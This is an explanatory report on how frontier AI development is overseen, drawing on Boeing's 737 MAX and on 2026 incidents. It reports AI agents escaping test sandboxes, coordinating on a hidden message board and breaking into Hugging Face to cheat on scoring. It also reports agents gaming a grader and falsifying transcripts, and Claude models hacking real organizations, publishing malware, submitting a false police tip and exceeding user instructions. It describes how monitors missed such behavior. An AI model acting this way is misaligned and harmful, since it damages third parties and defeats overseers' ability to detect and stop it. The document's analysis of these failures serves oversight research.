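# Human Oversight of Frontier AI Development

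## What is there to oversee when a company builds a frontier AI model?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and somebody has to decide what to research, what data to train on, which behavior to reward, who may use the result and when to stop. Human oversight of frontier development means that people can see, understand and judge this work, and can change or stop it. They oversee the work of colleagues and, increasingly, of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser.

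### From research idea to incident response

Companies differ in the details and the stages overlap, but most frontier models go through them in roughly the same order.

Work begins with choosing what to try. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers come up with ideas and rank them, then design experiments, run them and analyze the results, which suggest further ideas. An idea might be a new training technique or a guess about why a model behaves oddly. Ranking matters because computing power is limited and ideas can't be tested without it. At this point, a research lead can decide not to pursue a line of work, such as a method that would make models much better at hacking before anyone knows how to contain them.

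In pretraining, the developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it makes fewer mistakes. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any particular task. Someone has to approve the run, and could refuse. Approval matters more than it might seem to because a thief could copy the finished weights. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, points out that a company can withdraw a model from its customers or staff, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company holds the weights.

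Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to carry out tasks. The model makes an attempt, a grader (often a piece of software) scores it, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Because nobody writes the resulting behavior by hand, it depends heavily on what the developer chooses to reward. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which training rewarded the wrong behavior. An agent asked to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. A person who notices this in time can change the grader or halt the run. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, while some other research continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as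 the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety concerns.

During training, the developer saves and tests versions of the model, known as checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, reports such tests throughout the later part of training. Some used a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which shows testers more clearly what the model can do. Anthropic changed its training at several points after earlier versions misbehaved. At this stage, the developer decides whether a checkpoint's results are good enough to continue as planned.

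Next, the company starts to use the model internally, often before training has finished. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This stage can last for months or permanently. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*), and some models are never released. According to Stix and colleagues, an internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one, be accessible only to insiders or other AI systems, and be used for the company's most valuable work, including the design of the next model.

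At this stage, the company decides whether staff and their agents may start using the model. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as the tests during training looked satisfactory. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review. The company kept the model out of its agentic coding tools while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Research leaders then read a single recommendation and lifted the block.

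A company can limit a model's release to certain users, or release versions with different safeguards. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive work. Its leaders chose to do this, and the company notes that its safety framework, the published policy that links capabilities to safeguards, did not require it. Later in the year Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

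Incident response can begin at any stage. Somebody has to decide whether to stop a run and, just as important, whether to restart it. In early July 2026 OpenAI's security team found that agents had overloaded an internal software repository. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 agents had found a new route to the internet. For OpenAI's most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity by default unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

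### Seeing, understanding, judging and stopping

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. In practice, a person must be able to see what is happening, understand what it means, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or change it.

One episode shows how a check fails when any of them is missing. On June 27, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The staff had seen the activity and apparently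 could have ended it, but they misjudged it because they did not understand what it meant. The check would also have failed if the tool had raised no alert, or if the staff had judged correctly but lacked the authority to stop the run. Nobody can say whether stopping the evaluation that day would have prevented the break-in, though OpenAI accepts that early signals should have led to a faster response.

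Understanding is the hardest of the four to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has taken over their research, such as productivity per researcher and how often people have to step in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews these figures and finds that none of them measures whether staff understand the work. Neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger a limit, which leaves a gap in judgment as well.

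Developers have set such a level in advance for some dangers. OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. Fortune reports that the company put Astra, then unreleased, at that level in the summer of 2026. A rule like this makes it harder to dismiss a bad result, but someone still has to decide that the model has reached that level.

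Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from capacity, because a company can have good tools and skilled reviewers and still skip a check to save time or money. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI left capacity unused, whatever the reason. It already had software that read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and ran it on much of its training but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

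### Directing and checking, from inside and outside

People can take part in AI development by directing it, which means choosing the goals and methods, and by checking it, which means reviewing the work. If a researcher tells a coding agent to make training faster and accepts whatever comes back, they are directing without checking, and will miss errors and sabotage. A reviewer who reads every line of an experiment that an agent devised for itself is checking without directing, and may approve flawless work on a project that nobody should have started.

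A company can report that humans remain involved even if their role has changed a great deal. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift people toward checking whether AI agents have designed and run experiments correctly. They propose measuring how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and, separately, how many defects get past reviewers.

Who does the overseeing also matters. Internal oversight comes from the developer's own staff, managers and board, as when Anthropic's research leaders approved Mythos Preview for use by colleagues. It can have some independence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes auditors who would still be part of the company but would report directly to the board, not to the managers whose controls they examine.

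External oversight comes from people the developer does not employ, such as evaluators, regulators and courts. Some of these evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organizations, and used their findings in its own risk assessment. By that account, the testers could examine and judge the model, but the company decided what to do. External oversight can also come after the harm. Axios reports that in August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident.

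People inside a company can generally see more of its work than outsiders can, but they also have more to lose from a delay. The difference in what the two groups can see is greatest before a model is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that outside scrutiny often pushes a company to fix a model's problems once the model is public, but that there is no equivalent pressure during internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that policymakers know too little about internal use to measure or govern its risks.

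### Why a check at release is not enough

Companies normally test products before selling them, as carmakers do with crash tests and drug companies do with clinical trials. METR accepts that this approach suits AI insofar as the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, and regards pre-release tests as probably necessary. But it argues that a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, before a pre-release test could prevent it. Someone may steal the weights, or an employee may secretly misuse the model. The model may also pursue aims its developers did not intend, during training or while it helps with research.

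When METR published this argument in January 2025, it relied on comparisons with pathogen research and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before deployment. The case still rests largely on analogy for theft and insider misuse, but there is now direct evidence of misbehavior during training and internal use. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face break-in, so a check at release would never have taken place.

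Checking a model before internal use helps, but it can miss serious problems. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and internal use of an early version began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs for every user. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. The review missed the most worrying behavior because automated tests don't imitate very long working sessions well, the worst actions are rare, a small test group tries fewer things than a whole company does, and reviewers with only one day tend to focus on blatant failures.

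Anthropic found those problems by monitoring the model while its staff used it. This complicates the demand that a developer prove a model safe before employees use it, because internal use supplied evidence that the tests could not. Approval at the start of internal use also leaves much unresolved, so someone with the authority to withdraw the model has to keep monitoring it afterwards.

### How this differs from Article 14 of the EU AI Act

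"Human oversight" already has a legal meaning in Europe, but it concerns AI systems in use rather than their development. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers high-risk systems, which include some uses of biometric identification. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, these rules apply from December 2, 2027 for one group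 of high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for the other.

Overseeing development calls for much the same abilities, but the person oversees something different. An operator who checks a face match can reject the match or switch the system off, but cannot see the training run that produced the underlying model and had no say in whether the developer should have started it.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and these apply during development, before release. It is an open question whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Pistillo concludes that it could apply to systems used internally, unless the developer built and used them solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo also concludes that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. A model used only to help design its successor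 comes very close to the exception for scientific research and development.

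## Why should people be able to check and stop this work?

A developer already has reasons to be careful. It doesn't want thieves to take its weights or a scandal to drive away its customers. Anyone arguing for oversight, especially by outsiders, has to explain why those reasons are not enough. The four main arguments rest on different premises and support giving overseers different powers, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

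### Four arguments for oversight

One argument is based on consent. Frontier development can hurt people who have no part in it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These people did not agree to the risk, and they can't avoid it by declining to buy a product. If a company imposes a serious risk on people, somebody who answers to them should be able to examine the risk and refuse it. The company's managers can't fill this role because they answer to its owners.

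That last step is the weakest. Drivers and power stations also put strangers at risk without their consent, and individual strangers don't get a veto. Societies usually make rules for the larger risks and leave the rest to the courts, so the argument depends heavily on how large the risk from frontier development is. Outsiders also stand to gain from the technology, in medicine for example, and they haven't consented to a delay either.

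Competition can discourage caution even at a company whose leaders want to be careful. Suppose two developers would each like another month of testing before they use a new model. A developer that skips the month gains a lead if the other takes it, and avoids falling behind if the other skips it too. Each therefore has a reason to skip the month, although both would prefer that both took it. A rule that binds both would let them take the month without falling behind each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends some government intervention on roughly these grounds. As Frazier (2026) explains in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Amodei wants governments to step in where AI companies face collective action problems, and to impose no more burden than necessary.

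Being careful probably doesn't always make a company fall behind its competitors, though. Business customers may pay more for a model they trust. Companies will also accept some delay on their own: Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release when its own framework did not require it, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Neither case shows how long they would wait if a rival kept going. A common rule also has to cover the main competitors, which is harder when some of them are in China.

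Some errors can't be undone, and this is the third reason for checking first. A company can't recall weights once a thief has copied them. In the extreme case, people could lose control of AI systems and never regain it. The reasoning is a comparison of costs. A check is worth making if

p × d × H > C

where p is the probability of the error, d the chance that the check detects it in time, H the harm that would remain after any repairs, and C the cost of the check. Take some invented figures. A check costs $10 million and detects half of all errors, and an error would do $10 billion of damage that nobody could repair. The check pays for itself if the probability of an error is above 1 in 500. If the company could repair 99 percent of the damage cheaply afterwards, the probability would have to be above 1 in 5.

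The probability p is hard to estimate for loss of control because nobody has a record comparable to the past break-ins people can at least study for theft, and estimates vary enormously. If the harm H is the end of humanity, the formula favors almost any check at almost any value of p, so it doesn't help people choose between checks. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since some patients will die before a treatment arrives.

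Finally, outsiders can't judge a risk without information that often only the developer has, such as how it trained a model and what its staff saw during tests. Frazier observes that AI companies have no clear business interest in disclosing some facts about their training that are probably essential to governing AI well. But the developer may not know the risk either. When Anthropic approved Mythos Preview for internal use, it did not know about the incidents that would follow, so it could not have disclosed them.

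The information argument supports letting outsiders see the work, but not letting them stop it. An argument for the power to stop it has to appeal to consent or to irreversible harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a well-documented case of a regulator that had the power to stop a product and approved a dangerous one anyway.

A manufacturer can't sell an aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA has too few staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has authorized people in the industry to do some of the checking on its behalf. The *Final Committee Report* (2020), an investigation by Democratic staff for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that the manufacturer's employees were meant to handle familiar, low-risk designs, while the FAA stayed directly involved with anything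 novel or critical to safety.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position affected the plane's stability. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns and then adapted it for low speeds, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, Boeing did not fully inform the FAA about these changes.

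Some Boeing employees had seen the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test. The House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and the rules did not require Boeing to do so. In 2013 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed that the company should not emphasize MCAS as a "new function", because doing so could increase costs, certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another concern, about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, reached Boeing's engineers but not the FAA.

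These employees were under pressure. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, and the program's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. To save money, the company cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure".

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

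The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees.

Investigators disagree about how much delegation itself was to blame. The House staff call it excessive and describe FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favor. The international review, as quoted by Quartz, held that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA stays properly engaged, which it had not. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. The wider record partly supports Dickson. Over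 five years, airlines worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the international review gives certification much of the credit. The FAA had delegated work for decades, so its ignorance of MCAS explains the failure better than delegation alone.

### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

The most useful lesson is about who decides that something is new. Boeing's description of MCAS helped determine how closely the FAA looked at it. US rules also let Boeing certify the MAX as a modification of a 1967 design, with new scrutiny mainly for the parts that had changed. The international review found that this approach worked for separate changes but missed their combined effect. An AI developer also decides what counts as new when it judges whether a new version of a model differs enough from the last one to need a full set of tests. If it compares each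 checkpoint only with the one before, it could miss the combined effect of many small changes.

The review also warns that, as systems grow more complex, a manufacturer can comply with every regulation and still build something unsafe. An AI developer can likewise follow its own safety framework and still build an unsafe system.

Boeing's case also shows why it matters who employs an inspector. Boeing paid the people who acted for the FAA. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies have a different employer, which should help, but they still depend on those companies for access.

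Other parts of the comparison fail, mostly in ways that make AI harder to oversee. The FAA could refuse a certificate, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when their staff could start using new models. Aviation regulators have decades of accident data and detailed standards that cover even how many seconds a pilot needs to react. Engineers could trace the crashes to a piece of software and rewrite it, but they can't rewrite a trained model's behavior in that way. Grounding works because authorities can find every airliner, but they couldn't find every copy of stolen model weights. An unfinished model can endanger the public, unlike an unfinished airliner in a factory.

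AI is easier to oversee than aviation in one respect. A developer can record nearly everything an agent does on its systems and search the record with software, at far less cost than a flight test. Overseers could in principle see more of an agent's work than the FAA ever saw of Boeing's.

### Do reputation and liability already do the job?

Some people think companies already face enough discipline without new checks. A company that harms people loses customers and faces lawsuits, and its managers know this in advance. They also know better than any regulator which precautions work, and the prospect of paying damages leaves them free to choose the most effective ones. Legislators may write rules about the wrong things. Frazier shares this worry about legislators, and warns that high compliance costs can favor established companies and concentrate power.

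This reasoning works only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the company and can make the company pay. A plane crash is about as easy to notice and trace as any harm, yet Boeing was slow to change. HeraldNet reports that in January 2019, between the two crashes, the company told the FAA it still believed that flight manuals did not need to mention MCAS. Senate Commerce Committee investigators later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to recertify the plane. Earlier penalties had been light. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle enforcement cases, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The House staff compared this with the company's gross profits of more than $80 billion over the period in which most of the violations occurred.

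One company's conduct doesn't refute the whole argument, and heavier penalties might have worked better. The grounding of the MAX was a much heavier penalty, and it had lasted 18 months when the House staff reported. But it came after 346 people had died on the two flights.

Courts also can't make a company pay more than it has. If a company is worth $100 billion, its owners lose as much from a disaster that costs $100 billion as from one that costs $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Governments could require companies to carry insurance that covers more of the loss. A sensible insurer would then want to inspect a company before insuring it, which would be a form of external oversight.

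### Can a weak check be worse than none?

A reviewer who lacks time, knowledge or power will approve nearly everything. Others may then take the approval as evidence of safety and become less careful. For example, if a reviewer catches one serious fault in ten, but colleagues make 12 percent more serious faults because they trust the reviewer, more faults get through than if there had been no reviewer.

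Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, developed this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; final version 2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in making decisions. The evidence suggested that people can't reliably provide this oversight. Green concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

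Green criticizes relying on people to review individual decisions, but still wants oversight of government algorithms. Under the institutional oversight Green proposes, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human review of it works. The public would then examine that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is patchy. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times that human overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review. This helps explain the problem but adds no new data. The AI companies provide more direct examples. OpenAI's on-call staff misread the alert of June 2026, and Anthropic's one-day review missed Mythos Preview's worst behavior. The OpenAI case closely resembles the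 ones Green had in mind, because a person had to judge one output of an automated system quickly. Neither failure shows how often such reviewers succeed.

The 737 MAX is also a problem for Green's alternative. The FAA had legal powers and expert staff, but it still approved the plane without understanding MCAS. A later audit of Boeing's 737 and 787 production again found weaknesses in the agency's oversight, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*). Giving oversight to an institution doesn't guarantee that anyone there has the time or information to do it.

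Green's objection is a good reason to test checks before relying on them. A company can plant known faults in a piece of work and count how many its reviewers find. If they miss most of the faults, nobody should treat their approval as evidence of safety. The company can also publish what the reviewers examined, how long they had, and how often they changed or stopped something.

### Should society prepare for AI instead?

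Another objection accepts that AI is dangerous but holds that society's main defense should be resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make this case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), where they call resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, which limits what anyone can achieve by controlling a few developers. They also think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, so there should be time to adapt. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species.

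Kapoor and colleagues' argument is about priorities, and it leaves room for oversight. None of the four theses in their worldview opposes checks on developers or specifically proposes them. They describe making AI systems behave as intended as one of many defenses. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

They also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. They plan to look for it by testing agents on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Outsiders can run tests like these on models they can use, but such tests don't reveal how much research a company has handed to agents or what its unreleased models can do. Early warning therefore depends partly on access to developers.

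Resilience is also far behind. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. This supports the claim that resilience is neglected, but it also means that resilience can't yet replace control of developers. The two can help each other. For example, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, so they had a chance to fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model.

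### When each argument holds

Much of the disagreement over oversight comes from people having different harms in mind. If a released model gives a customer bad financial advice, the customer knows which company is responsible and can sue it. Reputation and liability work tolerably well in such cases, and an inspector inside the company would add little. But they work badly when victims can't trace the harm to the company, as with an attack that used stolen weights, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

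The case for a power to stop development is strongest when an error would hurt outsiders, the damage couldn't be repaired, and a check has a fair chance of finding the problem first. Without that last condition, a compulsory check only delays the work. Competition strengthens the case if a careful company would lose ground to its rivals and the rule binds those rivals too. The information argument holds as long as the developer knows something that outsiders could understand and use. If the developer doesn't understand its model either, disclosure won't help much, and people have to decide whether the work should continue without that understanding.

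The objection that oversight can create false assurance applies to any check that people trust more than its results justify, including a developer's own reviews. It is therefore not a reason to prefer internal oversight to external oversight.

Resilience deserves priority where similar models will soon be widely available whatever the leading developers do, and where society could recover from the harm. It offers much less protection in the months before release, when only one company has a new capability and hospitals, banks and power companies don't yet know they need to prepare for it.

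## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about existing checks?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models had acted on other people's computer systems without permission. Neither company had intended this, and most of the cases arose while staff were testing how well the models could hack. The cases also tested the companies' checks, which were supposed to prevent such behavior or at least reveal it quickly.

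### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its hacking evaluations in isolated environments without direct internet access, and meant each agent to work alone. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do at full strength. The main remaining checks were the isolation and software that monitored the network for suspicious activity.

Agents began leaving messages for one another on May 12, during training. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden access. The responders who handled the June 27 alert also found the message board. Although two groups of staff had seen this evidence, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of a related security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed or understand what it meant.

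The evaluations resumed on July 7. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a new message board over the following days and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into part of the company's production systems and copied some private data and code.

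Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, in a statement quoted in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company began investigating its own agents on July 19, after an alert about activity on its internal network. On July 20 its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its role public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

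OpenAI then shut down the model that had driven the attack. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less involved of the two models in the attack. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff don't answer an alert.

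OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI has since improved it using lessons from the incident. An alert would also have given staff only another chance to stop the run, and they had already passed up one in June.

METR's investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did but provides little evidence about why the checks failed. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. OpenAI chose the dates they could study. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the explanation for the failure comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

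The records were also imperfect. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

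Anthropic had relied on isolation too. In its evaluations, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the environments. They were connected to the internet, although the instructions said there was no access. Neither company knew about the connection, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded the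 target was real.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It suspended its hacking evaluations that day, and by July 24 it had searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found all three cases. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organizations. The two organizations it reached had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

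That search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system in January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also reports this. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

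Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and reckless in pursuing their tasks. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Under the first explanation, the main remedy was better test environments. The second also requires changes in training, and means that Anthropic's pre-release tests missed a serious fault.

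*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes at Anthropic, including software that monitors for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also set security requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the past incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but those that review chains of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, which worries the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. OpenAI is relying heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, so this result is a problem for its plans too.

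### A false tip about a murder

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers less dramatic behavior. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In one case it sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

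The case that drew the most attention happened on July 18. Anderson (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing.

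Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

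The main check seems to have been the model's own restraint. Better isolation of the hacking evaluations would not have helped, because this task involved real webpages from the start. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which should prevent a repeat in those tests but makes them somewhat less realistic.

### How long it took to find out

| Case | Check in place | Who noticed | Time until the developer knew | Whom the developer told | Main changes |
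|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Isolated test environment, network alerts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days after the break-in began, though some staff had seen warning signs in May | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 | Wider chain-of-thought monitoring, clearer authority to stop a run |
| Three Claude break-ins, the earliest in April | Test environment meant to be offline, logs that nobody read in real time | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Irregular and the affected organizations from July 27, the public on July 30 | Real-time blocking, requirements for partners |
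| Fourth Claude break-in, January | The same | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months | The affected organization, then the public in September | A much larger search of past transcripts |
| Claude's actions on real websites, including the false tip of July 18 | Apparently the model's own restraint | Anthropic | At most 81 days for the tip | Philadelphia police on October 7, the public on October 9 | No live web access in internal evaluations |

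Comparing OpenAI's nine days with Anthropic's seven months makes OpenAI look better than it should. OpenAI staff first saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, almost eight weeks before the company began the investigation that uncovered the attack. The July attack was also far larger and noisier than anything Claude did, so it should have been easier to spot.

The two companies failed in different ways. Anthropic had the records it needed and found three cases within about a day of starting to look, but nobody had looked before then. At OpenAI, the June alert came only one day after agents gained administrator access to an internal system, but staff misjudged it. Faster alarms would have helped Anthropic a great deal, while OpenAI mostly needed its staff to share what they knew and take it more seriously.

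### Did the checks work?

There is a case that existing checks worked. Nobody is known to have suffered serious harm, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The hacking cases happened in tests without the usual safeguards, and both companies found that the safeguards they use for customers would have blocked or flagged much of the behavior. Both also went public quickly once they understood what had happened, OpenAI in a day and Anthropic in six days for its first three cases. Anthropic later published a less flattering account of its own models, which it could have kept private.

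These disclosures had useful effects. OpenAI's prompted Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's preparations for METR's review turned up the January case.

The harm was small, but mostly not because of the existing checks, so it is weak evidence that they work. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. Many of the agents had already stopped when their runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. The registry's own security systems removed the software that Mythos 5 had published. Anthropic's research model stopped on its own, but in most reruns from points in the same transcript it continued the attack. The harm also stayed small because the agents were trying to pass a test. A model trying to do damage could have used the same access to do something much worse.

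Chance played a larger role in Anthropic's discoveries than in OpenAI's. OpenAI might well have identified the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, because its own alert led staff to the stolen credentials. But that alert came six days after the attack ended, and it concerned OpenAI's own network. Without the news from OpenAI, the break-ins could have gone unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for much longer.

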